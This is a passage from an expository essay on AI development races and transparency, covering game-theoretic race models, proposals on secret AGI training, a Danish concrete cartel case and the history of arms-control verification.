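
and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with a probability of 70% and causes a disaster with a probability of 30%. The losers' precautions make no difference.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams play a Nash equilibrium, meaning each chooses the safety level that is best for it given what the others choose.

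Suppose that Firm A and Firm B are the only teams, that e is 1 and that µ is 2. If neither firm knows any capability, even its own, both take every precaution, so each wins half the time and the risk of disaster is zero. If Firm A cut its safety level to 0.9, it would win about 55% of the time, but one in ten of those wins would end in disaster. It would win without a disaster in 49.4% of races instead of 50%, so it has no reason to cut safety.

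If each firm knows only its own capability, each sets its safety level at half its capability. To see why, suppose Firm B does this. Its score is then equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, so Firm A's chance of winning equals Firm A's own score. Firm A's chance of success is therefore safety × (capability − safety), which is highest when safety is half of capability. A firm with a capability of 0.6 takes few precautions because they help it only if it wins, and it doesn't expect to win. The risk of disaster averages 33%.

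Now suppose Firm A has a capability of 1.5, Firm B has 1.3, and each firm knows both numbers. Firm B gets nothing if Firm A succeeds, so it is willing to drop every precaution, which would give it a score of 1.3. To stay ahead, Firm A can choose a safety level of no more than 0.2, which makes the risk of disaster 80%. If Firm A had known only its own capability, it would have chosen a safety level of 0.75, and the risk would have been 25%.

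Knowing a rival's capability can also reduce the risk. If Firm A has a capability of 1.6 and Firm B only 0.4, Firm A can take every precaution and still win, whereas it would have accepted a 20% risk if it hadn't known Firm B was so weak. But a lead large enough to allow full precautions occurs in only a quarter of races. In the rest the risk averages 56%, so the overall average is 42%.

The formulas in the paper give these risks for two firms:

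| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (µ) | Neither knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the bottom row, shared knowledge is safer than private knowledge. The firms are less hostile, and skill matters much less than cutting corners, so firms that know only their own capability take large risks anyway. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share what they know in such conditions, and to keep it secret when enmity is high or skill matters more. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

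Total ignorance, where firms don't know even their own capabilities, is the safest condition in every row of the table, but no forum can bring it about. AI researchers were close to it in 2013, when nobody knew how hard it would be to build a powerful AI. Developers now test their models constantly, so the realistic choice is whether firms know only their own capabilities or each other's as well.

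### When luck matters more than a small lead

The highest score always wins in that model, however small the margin, which makes close races unusually dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this assumption for two states developing a military technology. A state's chance of winning in their version is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

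where the lead is its score minus its rival's, and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A state that leads by 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6, and 98% if m is 20.

When m is high and the states are bitter rivals, public knowledge of capabilities is again riskier than private knowledge. When m is low enough, private knowledge is riskier. In the plotted case, which has high enmity, the switch comes at m = 6. Luck plays a larger part when m is lower, so cutting corners helps a state less. Two states that know they are level respond quickly by restoring their precautions. When capabilities are private, most of the danger comes from weak states taking risks to get ahead, and these states change their behaviour more slowly.

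Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with Cold War examples. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles fast. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a race that private information made worse. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 was public proof that the two countries were closely matched, and it pushed the United States to hurry its own satellite programme. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race with its rivals.

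These examples show how the model could apply to real events, but they don't test it, because they were chosen to fit it. The missile case is also ambiguous. Khrushchev made a public claim that nobody could check, so the case may be a lesson about unverified announcements rather than secrecy. If he had proved that he had hundreds of missiles, the Americans might have built theirs just as fast.

A visible gap between rivals isn't always reassuring. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a state that is behind holds off using a risky technology until it catches up, if the rivalry is moderate or the state is not very capable. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of that research, a larger gap makes the race more dangerous when the rivals are bitter enemies.

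It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, which describes many new AI models. But their model gives the whole prize to one winner, whereas several AI companies currently sell closely competing products. A firm that expects to make money even if it comes second has less reason to take risks.

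### Seeing a rival slow down

In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, each side chooses its precautions once and can't react to what the other does. Real developers can speed up or slow down from month to month, and some have said they would slow down if others did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied "I think so", according to *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

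A second paper by the same economists, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), examines when self-interested firms would keep to such an agreement. In its model, two firms continuously choose how fast to develop, from not at all to full speed, while safety research advances at its own slower rate. A disaster that would end both firms' profits could happen at any time, but only once the leading firm exceeds what safety research can handle. Each firm earns more as its own capability rises and less as its rival's does.

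The firms can agree to "pace", meaning to advance only as fast as safety research does, and to race permanently if either breaks the agreement. But each firm learns what its rival has built only when the rival deploys it. If deployment comes six months after development, and safety research moves at half the firms' full speed, a firm that cheats can gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival reacts.

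Some invented numbers show how much this delay matters. Suppose that a year of full-speed development raises a firm's profits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%, that the firms discount future profits at 30% a year, and that safety research again moves at half speed. Suppose also that going beyond what safety research can handle brings a constant risk of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then give the longest delay at which pacing can last:

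| Annual risk of disaster beyond the safe level | Longest delay between development and deployment |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | None, because pacing fails at any delay |
| 5.5% | 5 months |
| 6% | 10 to 11 months |
| 7.5% | 2 years and 8 months |
| 10% or more | Any delay |

Knowing a rival's capability made the one-off race riskier, but here it lets each firm keep a promise to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay by tracking models that the public hasn't seen. Even then, pacing is possible but not certain, because both firms may still race if each expects the other to, however short the delay. The firms in the model also agree on how great the danger is. Real developers don't, and in this example the difference between 4% and 10% changes the outcome.

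Faster information can also do harm in a race that unfolds over time. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can't start again, and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. If the delay tends to be long, neither firm may ever stop, because the one that stops first would fall too far behind before the other followed. But when the firms only partly trust each other to be rational, a modest improvement in detection can make matters worse, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, so neither wants to stop first. A larger improvement solves this problem.

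Agreements may also get harder to protect over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models how governments or firms could verify restraint while computing power grows. In every variation of the model that leaves the parties some time to respond to a breach, that time is shorter after two years than at the start.

### Should a company train its most capable AI in secret?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, argues against secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guesses that companies typically announce a new capability three to nine months after it first exists, and expects them to keep AGI secret for longer while using it to speed up their own research.

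In that case, a few dozen people would have to judge whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo expects the company to tell the White House early, partly because a president who already knows about the system will treat a later whistleblower as a traitor. The 1 March deal has the same weakness, because the government that would normally investigate is a party to it. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a dangerous system that the group believes is safe. Even if the system were safe, the group could use it to seize power.

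The usual objection to openness is that announcements spur rivals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) asserts that when a competitor announces a breakthrough, other developers feel pressure to release something quickly and often cut short their planned safety evaluations. Kokotajlo used to agree, but he changed his mind because he now believes that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway. He also expects the Chinese government to learn of breakthroughs through spying. On this view, secrecy mostly keeps the public uninformed. The Manhattan Project, for example, stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

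This reply works better for China than for competing American firms, which probably can't spy on each other as well as Soviet intelligence spied on the Manhattan Project. They could learn from a published test score which line of research works, and use the score to help raise money to pursue it. The reply also depends on rivals already working as fast as they can, so that Firm A's announcement can't make Firm B go faster. But if the heads of the leading companies mean what they say about pacing, and start to do it, their companies will have room to speed up, and an announcement could lead them to do so. Kokotajlo's argument would then be weakest just as developers began to show restraint.

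But that restraint would need openness too. A gap of three to nine months is long enough to matter in the pacing example, where a 5.5% annual risk allowed only five months. Secrecy might avoid provoking a rival that is trying to catch up, but it would keep that rival from trusting a promise to slow down.

Kokotajlo would keep a model's weights secret, so that terrorists couldn't copy it, but would have companies publish their best internal test scores once a model passes certain benchmarks. Companies would also publish a "safety case" explaining why they believe they aren't endangering the public, let their employees criticise it openly, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to models in internal use. He admits that this would help some bad actors and says he isn't confident in the details. One reader replied that openness wouldn't spread power, because whoever set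 the system's goals would still hold the power, and the government could take control of the project.

The dispute is hard to settle from experience. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing itself is likely to make developers more secretive. If so, finding haste and secrecy in the same company doesn't show which caused the other.

### How Danish concrete got more expensive

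Publicity can help a cartel keep prices high by revealing secret discounts sooner. Suppose two concrete makers each earn 10 a month while both keep their prices high. If one secretly offers discounts, it can take customers from the other and earn 15 a month. Once the other notices, it starts a price war in which both earn 4 a month for six months. The discounts bring in an extra 5 a month and the war costs the cheating firm 36 in lost earnings, so cheating pays only if the other firm takes more than about seven months to notice.

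*Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) describes an example that Denmark's competition authority, the Competition Council, created by accident. Danish makers of ready-mixed concrete published list prices but gave customers confidential discounts, often of more than 25%. The Council thought builders would get better deals if they knew what others paid. In October 1993 it decided to collect actual invoice prices for two grades of concrete from 18 plants in three regions. Roughly every three months, it published each plant's list price, average price and average of the five lowest prices, with a delay of about three months.

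The first figures came out in April 1994. Within a year, average prices for the two grades rose 15–20%, while general inflation was 1–2%. The change was sharpest around Aarhus, Denmark, where prices at four plants rose 20–25% between April and July. Before then, some plants' prices had differed from the local average by up to 30%. By late 1995 the differences were down to 2–4%, and the biggest discounts had gone.

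Danish construction recovered in 1994, but this doesn't explain the jump in concrete prices. Concrete production that year was still below its 1991 level. In 1987, when output was more than 50% higher than in 1994, the plants used only about 41% of their capacity, and their delivery lorries also had spare capacity. Rising costs don't explain the jump either, because wages and energy prices barely moved and cement got cheaper.

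The regional pattern supports Albaek and colleagues' explanation that publication weakened competition. Prices rose most around Aarhus, where the published figures covered nearly the whole local market. They rose less in Copenhagen, where the Council had sampled only half the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where many plants may already have had no close competitor.

But the evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive, because the study has only seven rounds of prices and no region without publication to compare them with. The Council had some earlier prices but refused to share them, so it is impossible to check whether prices were already rising. The Council stopped publishing the prices in 1996, after finding that the gap between list prices and actual prices had narrowed only because actual prices had risen. Albaek and colleagues also cite two studies of American railways, which concluded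 that freight rates rose after Congress made the companies disclose their contracts with customers.

Once the government was publishing each firm's discounts, the concrete makers may not have needed to meet and fix prices, and Albaek and colleagues don't claim that they did. An AI forum could likewise reduce the number of secret agreements by giving firms a way to coordinate without them. Anyone who judged the forum by the number of secret meetings would then call it a success, even though the public was no better off.

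### Safety promises and agreements to do less

Openness could help AI developers keep a good promise in much the same way. Suppose Firm A and Firm B promise at a summit to finish four months of tests before deploying any agent. Each worries that the other will stop after one month. If an evaluator they both trust reports on each firm's progress every month, neither can gain much by cheating, because the other will soon find out.

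Now suppose both firms would rather test for one month, but each worries that the other will offer banks and hospitals a better-tested agent. A forum publishes how long each firm tested each model. If Firm B goes back to four months, Firm A sees it at once and does the same, so Firm B pays for the extra tests without winning many customers. Firm B may expect this and stay at one month. The published figures have then helped to keep standards low, without the firms having to contact each other.

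Nobody has shown that AI developers behave like this, and the comparison with concrete has limits. Prices are easy to compare, while answers as vague as those to the G7 questionnaire would be little help in enforcing any agreement. A better form, with exact and verified figures, would help firms keep both good and bad agreements. The Danish concrete makers' trade association didn't collect prices, and Albaek and colleagues suspect this was partly because members who gave secret discounts would have lied about them. The invoices that the government collected were much harder to fake.

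Customers and governments can also read what a forum publishes, which should make it harder for developers to keep an agreement to do less testing. A bank could refuse to buy an agent that was tested for only one month, and a regulator could set a minimum. But this works only if they have the power to act. Danish builders could also read the published concrete prices, and they still paid more because fewer than five plants could typically deliver to any one site. Similarly, if every leading AI developer tests for only one month, a bank that wants four months of testing can't get it from any of them.

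Even an agreement among firms to slow down resembles a cartel. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention to slow AI could mainly protect established firms' profits. Evaluators could confirm that the firms were keeping to the agreed pace without knowing whether safety required it. Someone would have to check that separately, and competition authorities would probably want to check it too.

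### Which information is safest to share?

The likely effects depend on the kind of information. Only some of these judgments have a model or a study behind them, and none comes from observing AI developers:

| Information | Likely benefit | Likely harm | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: what a model can do | Lets rivals check a promise to slow down | Makes close rivals cut corners | Race models, which disagree about when each effect is larger |
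| Safety practice: which tests a firm ran and what it did about the results | Reassures rivals that they can afford to be careful | Helps firms settle on the same low standard | Inference, partly from Danish concrete |
| Incidents: what went wrong | Warns others and makes the danger harder to dismiss | Reveals flaws, and may discourage firms from reporting | Mostly inference |
| Release plans: what a firm will deploy and when | Gives testers and governments time to prepare | Lets rivals agree on a date or rush to beat it | Inference |

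Sharing information about capability seems to do the most harm when rivals are close, hostile and free to cut corners, and have no agreement to slow down. If they do have an agreement, the information becomes much more useful, though they might not need all of it. An evaluator could confirm that Firm A's unreleased agent was below an agreed limit without revealing its scores or how Firm A built it. This would tell Firm B less about how to catch up, but a report that Firm A was just below the limit could still alarm Firm B.

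Capability is also different from technical knowledge. *The IAEA Solution* models a bargain in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and in return the leading competitor shares some of its other discoveries. Such a pact can sometimes reduce the risk without an outside enforcer. The leader could share those discoveries privately.

In the race models, each side knows or guesses its rival's capability and infers how careful the rival will be. The models don't cover firms that can observe each other's precautions directly. A firm that wrongly believes its rival has stopped testing would probably feel less pressure to stop if it learned the truth. But if the rival really has stopped, disclosure could persuade the firm to stop too. A legal minimum would limit that danger by preventing firms that compare practices from all dropping below it.

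Incident reports are probably the safest information to share widely. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a higher risk of disaster makes pacing easier to sustain, so a report that convinces both firms they have underestimated the risk could make them more careful. One of the 272 specialists surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) thought that governments could cool the race by helping competing developers report incidents and share information. However, an incident can also advertise a capability, such as an agent's ability to break into a hospital's network.

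Release plans call for the most care. Danish concrete makers apparently coordinated using prices that were three months old, and planned release dates would be even more useful to firms that wanted to coordinate. A security institute needs the date in advance so that it can test the agent before release, but it can ask each firm separately. If a forum instead asked Firm A and Firm B to announce their plans publicly, the firms could settle on the same release date, such as 1 March, without meeting in secret.

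## What did arms control transparency reveal, and what did it miss?

Governments have learned a lot from arms control agreements about the weapons that other countries declared, and much less about the ones they hid. Some of the worst violations became known because someone defected or the violating country lost a war. Inspectors found others, usually once they had permission to look beyond the sites a government had declared.

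| Regime | What members must do | Who checks | What it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | File a declaration every year | Nobody | A huge Soviet weapons programme |
| UN arms register | Report imports and exports of major weapons | Nobody | Sales that neither side reports, and most weapons made at home |
| Nuclear safeguards before 1991 | Declare nuclear material and admit inspectors | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Iraqi work in undeclared buildings |
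| Chemical Weapons Convention | Declare and destroy stockpiles, and open chemical plants to inspectors | A permanent inspectorate in The Hague | Chemical weapons that Syria kept or made after joining |
| Vienna Document | Report forces and large exercises, and accept visits | Other members | Exercises split up or called without notice |
| Open Skies Treaty | Accept unarmed observation flights | Other members | Areas where the host restricted flights |

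### Declarations without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans governments from developing, making or stockpiling germ weapons, but it has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange annual declarations on subjects such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. In 1991 they added vaccine factories and past weapons programmes. Members face no penalty for failing to file, and until the early 2020s fewer than half of them did so in any given year. Many governments still don't let the public read their declarations.

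The Soviet Union was one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three depositary governments and also its worst violator. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that developed germ weapons alongside the military's own laboratories. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. When the treaty's annual declarations began, the Soviet government filed them but omitted the weapons work.

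Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, exposed the programme's scale when he defected to Britain in 1989. The British and American governments raised his account with Moscow privately and obtained visits to several institutes in January 1991, where their hosts denied everything. Russia described the programme in its 1992 declaration only after Boris Yeltsin had admitted it that year. The private talks had given foreign experts access to the institutes before the public declarations disclosed the programme.

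In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added site visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. It argued that the visits wouldn't catch a determined cheat and would put biodefence and commercial secrets at risk. These objections are compatible, because a visit could expose secrets and still miss a violation.

The UN Register of Conventional Arms relies on publicity alone. The General Assembly created it in 1991, after many countries had sold Iraq the weapons it used to invade Kuwait. Every year governments report how many tanks, combat aircraft, warships and other major weapons they bought and sold abroad, and the United Nations publishes the reports. The one crude check is that a sale should appear in both the seller's report and the buyer's. The two often don't match, though many of the mismatches come from different definitions and dates.

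More than 120 governments reported to the UN Register of Conventional Arms in its best years, around 2000, but fewer than 50 did in some later years. China stopped reporting for about a decade in protest at US reports of arms sales to Taiwan. The register allows a crude cross-check because exporters and importers are both asked to report the same transfer. The G7's questionnaire for AI developers lacks even that, because no second party files a report on the same model.

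### Why inspectors missed Iraq's nuclear programme

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the IAEA checks that they comply. Before 1991, inspectors mostly measured the uranium and plutonium at declared plants to make sure none was missing. These checks could reveal that a government had diverted declared material, but not that it had built a separate secret plant.

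Inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre, at Tuwaitha, while scientists worked on enriching uranium in other buildings at the same complex. Outsiders had suspected a weapons programme but "grossly underestimated" it, according to *Strengthening IAEA Safeguards*, a study of the lessons from Iraq. The IAEA learned the programme's true size only after the Gulf War, when the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to open its sites. The Heritage Foundation's *Controlling the Bomb* concludes that the discovery was possible only because Iraq's defeat forced inspections on the country.

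Inspections before the war were narrow partly because governments wanted them to be. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1997), some countries thought the agency should verify declarations and not go on "fishing expeditions" for undeclared material. They were also sensitive about the agency using information from spy satellites and other national intelligence. The IAEA depends on the consent of the countries it inspects, so it could not easily have adopted a more suspicious approach on its own.

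After the war the agency's board reaffirmed its right to demand a "special inspection" of undeclared places, and the agency soon tried to use this right in North Korea. North Korea had declared a small amount of plutonium in 1992, but the agency's chemical analysis suggested that it had separated more. American satellite photographs, which the board saw in a closed session, appeared to show hidden waste sites. When the agency asked to inspect them, North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the treaty.

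The North Korean declaration was still useful because it gave inspectors a specific statement to check against their samples. But they needed physical evidence from the site to detect the lie, and once they had detected it, they could not make North Korea let them in for further inspections.

In 1997 the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that a country can sign on top of its ordinary safeguards. A country that signs must declare much more, including uranium mines, research on the nuclear fuel cycle and factories that make parts for enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit these places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take swabs that reveal tiny traces of nuclear material. By the mid-2020s more than 140 countries had an Additional Protocol in force. But signing is voluntary, and a country can stop cooperating, as Iran did in 2006 after applying its protocol for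 about two years.

According to a 2012 Carnegie Endowment analysis, the agency also began combining many sources of data to look for secret activities, and did fewer routine inspections of declared ones. The agency called this "information-driven safeguards". Many member governments did not understand what its experts were doing, which probably made them more suspicious of the agency.

### Chemical plants and undeclared stocks

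The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the strongest routine inspections of any of these treaties. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, watched governments destroy more than 70,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons and confirmed in 2023 that they had finished. It also visits ordinary chemical factories, most of them private, to check that they are not making banned substances.

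The known failures involved weapons that governments had not declared. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and gave them up. Inspectors never accepted its declaration as complete, and international investigators later found that its forces had used sarin, a nerve agent, in 2017. In September 2017, Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in front of inspectors. Six months later, somebody poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, with Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The treaty's list of chemicals that members must routinely declare did not include Novichok until 2020, although the treaty already banned using any poison as a weapon.

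The treaty's formal remedy is the "challenge inspection". Any member can demand one at any site in another member's territory, and the country concerned may not refuse. The treaty's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. But the inspected country can take up to 108 hours to let the team into the site, and can cover equipment or papers that it considers unrelated. A US law also lets the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds.

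No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention had demanded a challenge inspection by the mid-2020s, even over Syria or Salisbury. A government that did so would have to hint at how it knew where to look. It would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing, and it might face a demand in return. The threat of a challenge inspection may still deter some cheating, but that is hard to show because no member has used the power.

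### Soldiers, tanks and overflights

European governments, the United States and Canada have also tried to make surprise attacks harder. Under the Vienna Document, adopted in 1990 and last updated in 2011, they exchange yearly figures on their forces and accept a few short-notice visits. They must announce exercises of at least 9,000 troops six weeks ahead and invite observers to those with 13,000 or more.

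These thresholds are easy to get around. In 2017, Russia and Belarus said a joint exercise involved 12,700 troops, just under the number that would have required them to invite observers. Some Western estimates were several times higher. A government also doesn't have to give advance notice of an exercise if the troops themselves get none. In February 2014, just before it seized Crimea, Russia announced a snap exercise of about 150,000 troops.

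In early 2022, as Russian troops massed near its border, Ukraine used the Vienna Document to demand an explanation, and Russia did not answer. Satellite photographs and American intelligence had already revealed the troops, so the request uncovered nothing new, but Russia's silence made its claim to be holding ordinary exercises less believable. After the invasion, Russia stopped supplying its yearly figures on its armed forces.

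The Open Skies Treaty let its members, 34 at the peak, fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory to take photographs. Any member could obtain copies of the photographs, which helped countries with no spy satellites. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point out that the treaty also protected the country being photographed, which could inspect the plane beforehand to check that it carried only the agreed sensors, or insist on supplying its own plane.

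Members of the Open Skies treaty made more than 1,500 flights before it began to break down. The United States left in 2020, complaining that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the border with Georgia, and Russia left the following year. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* counts Open Skies among several abandoned treaties that had made East-West competition more predictable. It also notes that in 2023 Russia suspended its part in the transparency measures of New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. These arrangements worked best when relations were fairly good and failed as relations worsened, when governments had most reason to want them.

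### When no amount of inspection is acceptable

Arms races are expensive for everyone, but Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that governments don't agree to stricter inspections because inspections often reveal too much. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles may also learn where its guards sleep and which radar is broken. The inspector's country could use this information to attack or to arm itself more effectively.

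A simple example with invented numbers shows how this can make an agreement impossible. Suppose Country B promises not to build a certain missile, but could hide a workshop for it at any one of its bases. Country A's inspectors visit a share p of the bases, chosen at random, so p is also their chance of finding the workshop. Country B gains 30 if it cheats successfully and loses 20 if the inspectors catch it. It will keep its promise only if

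20 × p ≥ 30 × (1 − p)

which means the inspectors have to visit at least 60% of the bases.

But Country A also learns how to attack from each visit to Country B's bases. Suppose the agreement is worth 10 to Country A and a surprise attack would be worth 20 × p, where p is the share of bases its inspectors have seen. If they see more than half, Country A does better by attacking, so Country B can't safely show them more than 50%. Country A needs to see at least 60% before it can trust Country B. No level of inspection meets both conditions, so the two countries go on arming even though each would prefer not to.

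If a new sensor could detect the workshop while revealing half as much about each base, an attack would be worth only 10 × p. That is never more than the agreement is worth, so the inspectors could visit any share of the bases from 60% upwards. Reducing Country B's gain from successful cheating to 15 would also help, because visits to 43% of the bases would then be enough to deter it.

Coe and Vaynman's own model runs over many rounds and lets Country A reward compliance with concessions. It reaches the same kind of conclusion, that an agreement with inspections is possible only if some level of openness would both deter cheating and be safe. If spies and satellites can already detect cheating well enough, the countries can make an agreement without inspections.

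In the model, the two sides could always make a deal if inspections revealed only whether a country was cheating, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect inspections, Country A would know at once that Country B had started to arm. It could then respond exactly as it would have without a deal, so it would be no worse off for having tried. The model therefore implies that distrust alone doesn't prevent arms control, because inspections could overcome distrust if they revealed nothing except cheating.

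### Iraq, the interwar navies and a missile treaty

Coe and Vaynman use the model to explain why Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Inspectors wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, and to question the office that had concealed the programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office ran his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had reportedly placed agents in the inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American leaders mostly took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war.

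Some scholars reply that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had nothing. Coe and Vaynman point out that American investigators did establish this after the invasion, at modest cost. However, those investigators were working in an occupied country whose government had fallen. Their work shows that enough access would have answered the question, but the access needed might have been extreme.

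UN inspectors uncovered Iraq's biological weapons programme through "painstaking detective work" and reported it four months before Saddam's son-in-law defected in August 1995, according to a 2004 analysis from the Carnegie Endowment. This account fits the dates better than the claim that outsiders discovered most of the programme only after he defected, since Iraq admitted in July that it had produced germ agents. But Iraq admitted to putting them into weapons only after the defection. The inspectors also traced Iraq's secret dealings with more than 500 companies in over 40 countries, so determined inspectors with broad powers can find more than a comparison with the 1980s would suggest.

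Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships by treaty but never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to how easily the powers could monitor one another's forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could report on it and the treaties needed no inspections. Limits on aircraft would have needed inspectors, because a factory making airliners could soon make bombers. Britain did not want inspectors. Its naval chiefs warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material were "dangerously low" and that this was acceptable only while other countries didn't know. British ministers also feared that France would stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it if the French saw how weak Britain was.

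The United States and the Soviet Union overcame the problem at least once. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to enforce a ban on medium-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own factories either. Meanwhile, Soviet leaders decided that their generals were using secrecy mainly to hide waste and incompetence. In the 1987 treaty, each side accepted continuous monitoring of one factory. A sensor at the Soviet factory could check whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

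These cases support the theory well, though Coe and Vaynman chose them and other explanations fit some of the same facts. They note that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes the cases important, but it doesn't show that fear of inspections caused the spending. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that the design of inspections hardly matters unless both sides are already open to a deal in principle. Vaynman's later book, according to the New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, finds that domestic political upheaval can sometimes make an agreement possible.

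Detection also achieves little if nobody acts on it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank critical of arms control, argues that the United States often avoids confronting violators to preserve an agreement, and continues to comply long after the other side has stopped. If Country B in the example above anticipates this response, it may expect to lose much less than 20 if caught, and even frequent visits won't deter it.

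### Why governments keep quiet about violations

Governments often know about a violation and don't tell anyone. In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan was misleading it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. The American government withheld them, although publishing them would have made it easier to organise other countries against the programme.

In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) attribute such silences to the risk of exposing how the government obtained its information. If it publishes a satellite photograph of a hidden plant, the owners learn that someone is watching and may move the work underground. If it quotes an intercepted call, they change their phones. But if the government leaves out these details, other countries have less reason to believe the announcement.

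During the wars in Yugoslavia in the 1990s, Germany released drone photographs of mass graves. According to an account quoted in Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance*, Serbian leaders then returned to the sites, dug up the bodies and scattered the evidence. The international tribunal for Yugoslavia later introduced procedures for protecting confidential material, and American officials gave it intelligence that helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević, the Serbian leader.

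Governments that would otherwise have to publish their evidence or stay silent can therefore give it in confidence to an international body, which checks it and announces only its conclusion. Carnegie and Carson tested this idea with new data on intelligence that governments gave to the IAEA, and with a study of all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that when the agency got better at protecting intelligence, governments shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

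The result is plausible, but other things changed along with the agency's ability to keep secrets. After 1991 it also gained new inspection powers and a strong motive to look for hidden plants, and the Cold War had just ended. Any of these changes might have led governments to share more, and could also have reduced the number of suspected sites. The Yugoslav case helps separate these explanations because the American government already supported the tribunal's aims when the tribunal changed its procedures.

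A government that shares intelligence confidentially can hand over evidence against its enemies and withhold evidence about its friends, and other countries can't see what it left out. A body that relies on such evidence may look impartial while a few intelligence services decide whom it investigates. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, concludes that sharing is risky for both the intelligence services and the inspectors but that effective verification depends on it.

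Publicity can also weaken the rule it is supposed to protect. In an earlier article, *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that exposing violations reveals how common cheating is and makes each cheat look more threatening to its neighbours. If countries learn that others are building nuclear weapons, they may start too. Officials who enforce the rules sometimes understand this and choose which violations to reveal.

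This complicates the case for an open forum on AI. Suppose Country C's intelligence service learns of the 1 March deal by reading Firm A's emails. It is unlikely to disclose the deal at a forum in Geneva, because Firm A would then secure its email and the service would lose its source. It might tell a small body that could investigate without revealing the source, if it trusted that body's staff. None of the UN's AI bodies has the power to conduct such an investigation.

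### What would an AI inspector count?

To apply arms control transparency to AI, governments would have to decide what to track in place of warheads. The model itself would be a poor choice because copies are easy to hide. A large model might consist of a trillion numbers, which at one byte each would fit on a drive the size of a phone. A developer could show inspectors that it had deleted one copy while keeping another, and the inspectors would have no equivalent of weighing plutonium to detect the second copy.

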